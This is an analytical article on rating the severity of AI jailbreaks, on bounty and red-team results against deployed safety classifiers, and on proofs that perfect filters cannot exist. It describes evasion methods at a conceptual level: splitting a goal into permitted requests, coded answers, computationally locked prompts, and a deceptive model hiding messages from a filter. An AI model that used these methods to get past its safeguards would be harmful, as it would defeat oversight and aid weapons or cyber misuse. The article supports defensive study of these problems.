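Adding points produces the wrong result when a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new. The product is then zero, however public and easy the technique is, but points for publicity and ease would still make the sum positive. Anthropic therefore has the assessor stop and assign CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

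The other axes don't need this rule because a score of 0 on them doesn't mean none at all. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. A secret technique scores 0 for discoverability, but someone else may find it next month.

The total sets a minimum level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it because of a severe individual result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. This partly deals with the problem of narrow but disastrous bypasses. The assessor might also raise it if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

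If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the bypass that took Fable 5 offline belongs at CJS-0. The officials who imposed the controls evidently thought it belonged near the top. The scale would have narrowed the disagreement to whether the technique could get anything out of Fable 5 that other models couldn't provide. People can test that, though the scale itself wouldn't have settled it.

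### The same answer at two different times

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In the first part of the example, Anthropic imagines that someone jailbroke a capable AI model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw. It assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew how to defend, so the jailbreak gets a severe rating.

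Anthropic then imagines someone jailbreaking a present-day model and getting the same answer. The flaw is now well known and every security scanner checks for it, so the attacker gains no capability beyond what is already freely available. The rating drops to CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it means a severity rating goes out of date. A CJS-3 jailbreak could become CJS-1 when a competitor releases a stronger model, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared against. Without them, a developer reading it six months later can't tell whether it still applies.

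Other scores, such as discoverability, can move the opposite way. When a researcher publishes a technique that only they knew, its discoverability score immediately goes from the lowest to the highest. The new score is accurate, since more attackers can now use the technique, but this scoring could encourage researchers to post jailbreaks online rather than report them privately. The developer may give a privately reported jailbreak a lower rating, and so treat it as less urgent.

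### Who decides what attackers already have?

Assessors measure capability gain against existing tools, so much of the rating depends on which tools they choose and how hard they try to use them. One assessor may give a weaker model a single attempt at a task and conclude that the model can't do it, while another may give it a hundred attempts, conclude that it can, and rate the same jailbreak lower.

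It is also unclear whether assessors should count other companies' jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and someone jailbreaks both. If assessors count each model as an available tool when they score the other's jailbreak, neither jailbreak adds anything. Both get CJS-0, although attackers now have an ability that neither developer wanted them to have.

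That situation is plausible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", found that two of four leading models could be jailbroken for under $300 each. FAR.AI published it with a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least some developers already run. A shared minimum would help because each developer's rating would depend less on its competitors' neglect.

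An alternative is to count a technique's spread as part of its severity. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring system that gives a jailbreak a higher score the more models and companies it affects. This captures a danger that the CJS scale could miss, but it doesn't show whether the jailbroken models give attackers anything useful, so an assessor would ideally want both measurements.

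### Should developers grade their own failures?

A developer has a reason to prefer low ratings, because a high one can bring bad publicity or, as happened to Anthropic, a government order. The rule that nobody can lower a CJS level after the calculation offers some protection, but a developer can still get a lower level by giving lower scores on the individual axes.

Developers know more than anyone else about their classifiers and can test what a technique unlocks with the safeguards off. That is a good reason to let them assess a bypass first, but not to let them make the final judgment of how serious it is.

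In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. This happens even though FAR.AI has connections with many developers through testing their models before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

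Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends handing the scale to an independent body and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers jailbreaks and other problems, such as attackers poisoning a model's training data. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. But the argument applies to any independent body, because it would have less to gain from a low rating.

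The same article warns against expecting too much from a score. CVSS measures how bad a software flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The US government's cybersecurity agency eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores and replaced that system with one that includes these factors.

The CJS axes similarly omit what the jailbroken model can access. The same technique is much more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on one that answers customers' questions about deliveries. Anthropic's response plans do take some account of circumstances. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to attack power grids or banks, it has promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports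 around the clock.

Since July, an industry group has also taken up the idea. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match axes in Anthropic's draft. A common system should stop each developer from inventing its own definition of "severe". But the forum's members are the companies whose models it would rate, so it doesn't provide the independence that Resilient Cyber wanted.

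Developers have also begun to use similar language when they release models. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The wording matches the top level of the draft scale, though the statement doesn't include a CJS score. Even if Anthropic meant that level, the model could still have had jailbreaks at the high level, one step below.

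### Outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, not every way people use computers to harm others. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud and scams, for example. The company, which publishes Claude's system prompts, also doesn't count getting Claude to reveal them as a cybersecurity risk.

The scale would be hard to transfer to biology or chemistry. A security researcher can run an exploit on a test machine and find out within minutes whether it works. Nobody can responsibly make a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so assessors must rely on expert opinion or a written list of criteria. Cunningham and colleagues used such a list to compare a jailbroken model's answer with the answer from a model without safeguards. This comparison measures how much of the model's help the jailbreak recovers, whereas the capability axis concerns how much that help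 adds to what a textbook or a weaker model provides.

The Log4Shell example doesn't carry over well either. A widely known software flaw is often less useful because companies have patched it, but there is no equivalent of a patch for a nerve agent. Once good instructions for making one are public, a jailbreak that reproduces them adds little, though the instructions remain dangerous.

For these subjects, Anthropic uses a cruder test. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers. This focus fits the concern about novices, but an expert might need only a narrow jailbreak.

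FAR.AI's leaderboard uses one measure, the cost to an attacker, for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. A price is easy to compare across fields, and an outsider can estimate it without the developer's agreement. But it measures only how hard the safeguards are to break. A cheap jailbreak that unlocks textbook chemistry may matter much less than an expensive one that helps a skilled team make a weapon.

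## How well do deployed classifiers hold up?

Anthropic has paid people to attack each generation of its classifiers. The results depend on who attacks, how long they keep trying, and what the company counts as a successful attack.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic ran its first large test on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

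In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody passed all eight levels of the challenge in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of one answer and rework the approach for some other questions. The remaining two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods weren't general enough to meet the challenge's rules.

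The participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated the users who kept triggering them and fixed any weaknesses it found.

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 did better. Red-teamers could earn up to $35,000, and they received sample questions with the grading criteria. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that worked on more than five of the eight target questions. Finding it took 30 hours, and no attack worked on all eight questions.

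This was the lowest rate of the four systems in the study, but it is based on only one vulnerability. If the system were no better than the older design with separate input and output classifiers, red-teamers should have found three or four vulnerabilities, and there would be about a 12% chance that they found at most one. If it were only as good as the earlier cascade, that chance would be nearly 50%. So the production system is probably harder to break than the older design, but we can't tell from this count whether it is harder to break than the cascade.

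The Fable 5 bounty produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, and no universal jailbreak. SC Media puts the effort at about 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts. Outside organisations also failed to find a universal jailbreak on long hacking tasks. However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

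| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak; three other people passed all eight levels |
| Production system, January 2026 | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; one high-risk vulnerability |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |

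The absence of universal jailbreaks in the Fable 5 bounty offers limited reassurance. Participants in the 2025 challenge found one in 3,700 hours, and at that rate, 1,000 hours would turn up none about three-quarters of the time. The comparison is rough because the bounties differed in their subjects, prizes and participants. AISI's quick progress suggests that who is attacking matters more than the total hours spent.

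### Automated attacks and outside testers

Anthropic tests its models with an automated red-teamer that gets 400 turns and can rewind the conversation after a block. On short hacking tasks, the red-teamer succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

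For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and reran the test on several models. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic also hired outside testers, and one of their results shows how hard it can be to tell whether a safeguard has failed.

The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was ordinary repair work, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers split the task into permitted requests without revealing the goal. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model.

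In those ten sessions, the classifiers allowed requests that Anthropic wants them to allow, yet the testers still ended up with an exploit in four of the sessions. This is again the problem of the divided project, which a better classifier for single exchanges wouldn't solve. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it has not measured this.

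Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions, used an automated attacker with code files that contained known flaws. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws, which Anthropic allows, and in some cases to write inputs that demonstrate them, which is closer to writing an exploit.

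### The same attacks on four models

A company's tests of its own models don't show how its safeguards compare with a competitor's, because that requires running the same attacks on both. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four companies' leading models this way in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it failed on more than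 half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks did no better than the random ones against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

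The average cost is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It underestimates what an attacker who needs only one would spend, because many of the jailbreaks are near-duplicates and the attacker has to check that a promising one works reliably. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for each field. Outside biology, these estimates were $102–206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore depends on the method, but Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break by either one. All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

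The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, and it comes from a standard way of interpreting a zero. If a share p of all possible attacks were universal, the chance that n random attacks included none would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of attacks are universal, the chance that n randomly chosen attacks include no universal one falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, for example, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks are universal. An attacker choosing at random would then need to try more than 300 attacks, on average, to find one. Timm and colleagues converted a limit of this kind into an attacker's cost in dollars. The limit applies only to attacks built from the same parts, and someone with a different kind of attack might spend much less.

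The biology results should be read with care. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI writes that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that got harmful information in every field, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak in biology for that model.

Part of the reason may be that the automatic grader missed some biology jailbreaks. When people checked 600 of its decisions, they found that it had missed about 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a biology attack that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. However, the biology miss rate is based on just 60 successes, and ten biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold.

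Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The 600 checked responses included 200 from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and human reviewers found no real successes among those 200 after a second review.

Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may already have trained against similar attacks. If so, Fable 5's result is a better guide to known kinds of attack than to new ones. The comparison also covers each company's whole service, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from classifiers and how much from refusals.

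### The latest comparison

For models released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These numbers don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. An attack that works on one request in four would raise Gray Swan's percentage, but FAR.AI wouldn't count it. FAR.AI also wrote its attacks in advance, while many of Gray Swan's come from competitions in which people adjust to a model's responses.

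Gray Swan's percentages are useful for comparing models under the same attacks, but they are harder to use for estimating the risk from one determined person, who can try more than once.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at getting help with chemical weapons is

- Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − (1 − 0.057)²⁰ ≈ 69%
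- GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰ ≈ 25%

After 100 attempts, the figures are 99.7% for Neon and 76% for Astra. Astra's rate per attempt is a quarter of Neon's, but this advantage shrinks with repeated attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, as Gray Swan's competition in November illustrates. The 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 per participant, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance, more than 99% of the people who sent 200 messages would have had at least one success. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, actually had any. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. But those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, so it seems that someone who finds a working approach can use it repeatedly.

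An attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts depends on how they choose each attempt. If 5.7% of attack ideas always work and the rest never do, someone who tries 20 wordings of one idea still has only a 5.7% chance of success, while someone who tries 20 unrelated ideas has a 69% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 69%.

In the January 2026 test, Anthropic's red-teamers averaged about one attempt every half minute, so most attempts were probably variations on earlier ones.

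Account bans change the sum in the defender's favour, because the attacker may not get 20 attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and s the chance that a failed attempt gets the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

If s is 10%, an attacker who keeps trying until he or she succeeds or is banned has about a 38% chance of succeeding against a model with a 5.7% per-attempt success rate, and about a 12% chance against one with a 1.4% rate. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed against both models.

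A banned attacker can open another account. They would need about eight accounts on average against the better-protected model, compared with two or three against the other. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get, for example because the developer checks identities. Bans also harm honest users, since most flags are false positives.

### Attackers who don't enter bounties

A bounty can underestimate what the best attackers can do. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

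FAR.AI's comparison has a similar gap because it leaves out automated search, in which software repeatedly revises an attack based on the model's answers. Timm and colleagues explain that this method can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, but would have cost too much to run across all their attacks and requests. Their test therefore omits the kind of attack most likely to show a difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's automated red-teamer partly fills this gap for Anthropic's own models.

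Some people who find a bypass will never report it. Anthropic's top bounty of $35,000 is a good reward for a researcher, but a criminal group might earn more by using the bypass, and Anthropic expects attackers to want Fable 5's abilities for financial gain. The public programme it announced in July also lets researchers report cyber jailbreaks, but this only helps with people who want the flaw fixed. To find bypasses that nobody reports, the company has to notice the misuse in its own records.

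Bounties can also make the classifiers look weaker than they are in practice. Participants get feedback from graders, and they can fail thousands of times without losing access. A real attacker has to avoid a ban and has no list of correct answers. These advantages matter less if the attacker is an expert who can judge the answers without a grader.

### Long conversations and agentic tasks

Most of the published tests involve answering questions, but many cyberattacks would require a model to work as an agent over many steps. FAR.AI tested only chat, with one message and sometimes a prepared follow-up. It also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so its counts don't reflect any loss of capability.

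Long tasks give the classifier more chances to catch an attack. If a project needs 50 exchanges and each has a 90% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that all 50 do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This may help explain why Anthropic had seen successful attacks on simple hacking tasks but not on complex ones. The company also weighted the training data for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers towards long agentic tasks, because these would make widespread abuse possible.

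A long conversation gives the attacker more room to build up context and adjust after failed attempts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with both single messages and multi-turn conversations. The models ranked differently on the two kinds of test and failed in different ways. A model's results on single messages are therefore not enough to judge how it will hold up over a long conversation.

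The tests also cover few subjects. A classifier could have scored perfectly on chemical weapons and hacking and still let GAO's investigators obtain the information they did on bombs and the electrical grid.

### Why developers aim for slow and costly

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

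Judged by how long they take to break, safeguards on some leading models have improved. In AISI's tests, described in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), testers broke every system they tried, but for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A pass-or-fail test would have missed these differences.

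More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Davies reports that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. This fits FAR.AI's finding that the cost of an attack can differ by a factor of more than a hundred between models released in the same period.

The longer an attacker has to search for a way past the classifiers, the easier they are to detect. Someone who needs seven hours of failed attempts is likely to trigger the classifiers many times, which gives the developer a reason to look at the account. Someone who succeeds in ten minutes may trigger them only once or twice, as many honest users do.

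Fast repairs make an attacker's work longer and riskier. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and the attacker needs the model's help for six months. If the jailbreak keeps working, the attacker spends 30 hours on it. If the developer finds and closes each new one within a week, the attacker has to search about 26 times, which takes about 780 hours, and risks getting caught each time.

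This strategy depends on the developer noticing the bypass. An attacker who finds one and uses it sparingly may keep using it for months without paying for another search. The strategy also depends on the attacker's budget. A $14,000 price would stop most people acting alone, but a ransomware gang or a government could easily afford it.

Jailbreaking also has to be expensive on every model that could be used to do the same harm. In July, an attacker who couldn't jailbreak Fable 5 could switch to Grok 4.5, where finding a universal jailbreak cost FAR.AI an average of $58. Fable 5's safeguards still made a difference for hacking tasks that only the strongest models can do, but for anything Grok 4.5 could do equally well, they mostly determined which company's model the attacker used.

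## Could a classifier ever stop every bypass?

A classifier that blocked every request would stop every bypass but make the model useless. A perfect classifier would block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. Several groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no such classifier can exist. How much these proofs matter to a developer depends on whether the assumptions fit real systems.

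### Harm that depends on the reader

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that better machine learning could never fully solve the filtering problem, partly because the harm in a text can depend on what its reader can decode.

Suppose a filter reads only the model's answers. The model can answer in any code the user describes, and the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Any text could then be a harmful answer in code. If the rule forbids every text that the user could decode into something harmful, only a filter that blocks everything is guaranteed to enforce it.

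The conclusion is so strong partly because the rule is so strict. It forbids a weather report if there is any chance that the report is a coded recipe, whereas a real developer can work with probabilities. The proof also requires a model that applies codes without mistakes, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the models of 2023 often made them.

Their next argument, which needs no code, is about projects split across conversations, like the surprise party for Dana. A filter that judges one text at a time can apply its rule correctly to each part and still let the whole plan through.

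A provider could close both gaps by allowing only questions and answers it had approved in advance, but the model would then be little more than a very large lookup table.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider computer code. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop running. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what a program does. So no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but recognising malware is hard on real ones too.

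### What "impossible" means here

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it. This result assumes that the model could produce any text of any length.

A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition because a computer can search for them, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run does not. Any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

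A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the permitted answers as you like. The filter allows a long but finite list of permitted answers, which includes nearly all the ones the model is likely to write, and blocks everything else. The proof shows that this list exists but doesn't give a general way to write it.

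Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they can give only finitely many answers. The theorem therefore no longer rules out a perfect filter, which could in principle be a list of every forbidden answer. Nobody could compile that list either, so the practical problem remains.

### When the model has more computing power than the filter

A different proof comes from cryptography and concerns the gap in understanding between a small classifier and a large model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones to any filter that is much weaker than the model. Their main theorem has these premises:

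- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without doing a set amount of computing.
- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards.
- The filter can't read the model's weights or activations while it is in use.
- Harmless requests vary a great deal, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The model is one that the researchers designed for the proof.

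Some requests take more computing power to understand than the filter has, though the model has enough. More training data wouldn't help the filter with these requests, because it wouldn't add computing power.

The premise about puzzles is an assumption, but a common one in cryptography, and researchers have proposed several kinds of puzzle based on different hard problems. The premise about speed is true of most text-reading classifiers.

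The last premise limits the theorem most, because it means the theorem proves that filters fail for at least one model, not for every model. The researchers concede that the model in their proof may behave in a "contrived" way, but argue that someone who can't inspect a model, such as an outside regulator, needs a filter that works for any model. They also point out that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, including one in 2016 that took more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract.

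The reply is fair for a regulator who has to filter a model without seeing inside it, but Anthropic trains both the model and the classifiers and can test them together. The theorem's proof doesn't cover filters that can read the model's internals or have about as much computing power as the model. It therefore doesn't support the broader claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

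The theorem also doesn't show how many ordinary attackers could make such a request, how long it would take them, or whether any model on sale would understand it. A real model might understand the request and refuse it, or answer in plain words that a classifier reading the output could still block. The theorem does support the more modest worry, already raised by Zhu and colleagues' results on ciphers, that the gap will widen if models improve faster than the classifiers guarding them.

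### Does reading the answer get around the proof?

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that read both the request and the answer. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but only for harms that neither the filter nor the model can measure, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. The researchers accept that a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer.

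In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object to how this theorem sets up the problem. The model in the proof gives an answer containing a hidden message that only the measure of harm can decode. Villa and colleagues argue that such a model already fails a basic requirement, to behave properly when nobody is attacking it. On this reading, the theorem is about a sabotaged or deceptive model, which is a serious concern but a different one from a user tricking an ordinary model into giving a recipe.

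They also prove that if one AI system writes helpful answers, another checks them for harm, and each meets a formal definition of security at its own task, then the two together are secure. They expect the checker to be about as complex as the writer. The result means developers can work on the two tasks separately, but it doesn't show how to build a secure checker.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the cryptographic proof, concludes that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that a filter much weaker than the model fails in the worst case. It doesn't establish how many resources a developer needs to stop the attacks people actually attempt.

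Giving a classifier as much computing power as the model it guards isn't enough by itself to stop every bypass. When Anthropic used Claude's self-assessments to block answers, more than half of attacks still got through.

### Rewriting requests instead of blocking them

Some defences rewrite a suspicious request before passing it to the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on this approach. Suppose the defence leaves every safe request unchanged and treats very similar requests similarly. It must also leave unchanged some request exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, because there are safe requests as close to that one as you like. Under further conditions, some requests remain clearly unsafe after rewriting.

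This part of the proof doesn't cover a classifier that simply blocks requests, because blocking creates a sudden jump in output. One request may get a full answer while a nearly identical one gets nothing. For a finite set of requests, the paper proves that a complete defence must lose information by turning different requests into the same one. Blocking does this by design, because thousands of different requests all get the same notice.

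### Certificates for a whole region

Red-teaming can only show that particular attacks failed. A formal certificate is a proof that a classifier correctly classifies every input in a defined region, including inputs nobody has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to produce such certificates for toxic-text classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026).

A region of sentences is hard to define because changing one word can change the meaning completely. The researchers therefore worked with the list of numbers that a classifier computes from a text just before classifying it. The classifier's last step multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, as a linear probe does.

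They recorded these numbers for 10,000 toxic statements and drew a box around them, with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

lowest total = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + min(w₂l₂, w₂u₂) + … + b

If even this total gives a probability above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, and the box gets a certificate.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and b is zero. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1.5, the lowest total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches every point in the box. If the second number can go up to 3, the lowest total is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, so the classifier misses some points in the box.

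Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. None is a deployed frontier system. At both thresholds they tried, every box had a hole, whether they drew one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of similar statements.

A hole in a box is a combination of numbers, and it may not correspond to any sentence that someone could type. The researchers couldn't turn the holes back into text. Some boxes also fitted badly. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the toxic statements held back for checking, and the one for GPT-2 also contained many harmless statements.

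But some of the failures were real. Some toxic statements used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. This makes the main result less surprising, because a box drawn around a statement the classifier misses is bound to have a hole. The researchers could have found those mistakes by running the classifiers on the statements.

A less strict version of the test replaced the boxes with probability distributions fitted to the same data and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag.

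| Classifier | Share flagged at the balanced threshold | Share flagged at the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

BERT's perfect score came with many false positives. On 200 test statements, half of them toxic, lowering its threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 let it catch every toxic one, but 37% of the statements it flagged were harmless. Llama was by far the most accurate of the three on those statements, at 98.5%, yet it flagged a smaller share of its cloud than GPT-2 did. The share flagged depends on how well each cloud represents toxic text, so it can't be used to rank the classifiers.

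Even if the box had had no holes, the certificates would not have guaranteed that the classifier catches every toxic sentence. They cover only the classifier's last step, so a toxic sentence could still produce numbers outside the box. They also cover only the kinds of harm in the examples, and nobody has published such a certificate for a classifier that guards against weapons.

### Which replies answer which premise

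The impossibility proofs rest on different premises, so no single reply answers them all.

| Premise | Proof that needs it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The filter reads only the answer | Glukhov and colleagues, on codes | An exchange classifier also reads the request |
| The filter judges one text at a time | Glukhov and colleagues, on combining pieces | Developers can compare conversations and limit who gets access |
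| The filter is much weaker than the model and can't read its internals | Ball and colleagues, on requests | A probe reads the model's activations |
| An answer can have any length | Amer and colleagues | Real answers have a maximum length |

The reply about probes matters most for current systems. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers use very little compute of their own, which looks like the imbalance Ball and colleagues warn about, but their first stage is a probe that reads the main model's activations. If the main model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may contain the request's meaning, and the probe can respond to it.

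*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about testing models for hidden behaviour, which is a different task from filtering. Reading a model's internals gets around the barrier that faces an outside tester, and the remaining limit is the accuracy of the probe. The paper measures this as

quality = share of harmful cases caught + share of harmless cases passed − 1

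A probe that catches 95% of harmful cases and passes 99% of harmless ones scores 0.94, while one that guesses at random scores 0. Developers can measure and improve this score, but no probe has reached 1 on realistic attacks.

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain information a safety classifier could use. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On one public benchmark, their probe had an F1 score of 83.5 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard, a separate guard model more than 500 times the probe's size. WildGuard did slightly better on another benchmark.

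Like Anthropic, Khatri and colleagues argue that reading the activations gives defenders an advantage over attackers. But they left resistance to attack for future work, and they limited one of their three datasets to its plainly worded requests. Their results show that a model's activations often reveal harm in ordinary requests, which is easier to detect than harm in requests designed to mislead.

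Probes don't help when a user spreads a project over several accounts or lies convincingly about their job. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, which are standard in computer security. Their proofs don't apply to identity checks.

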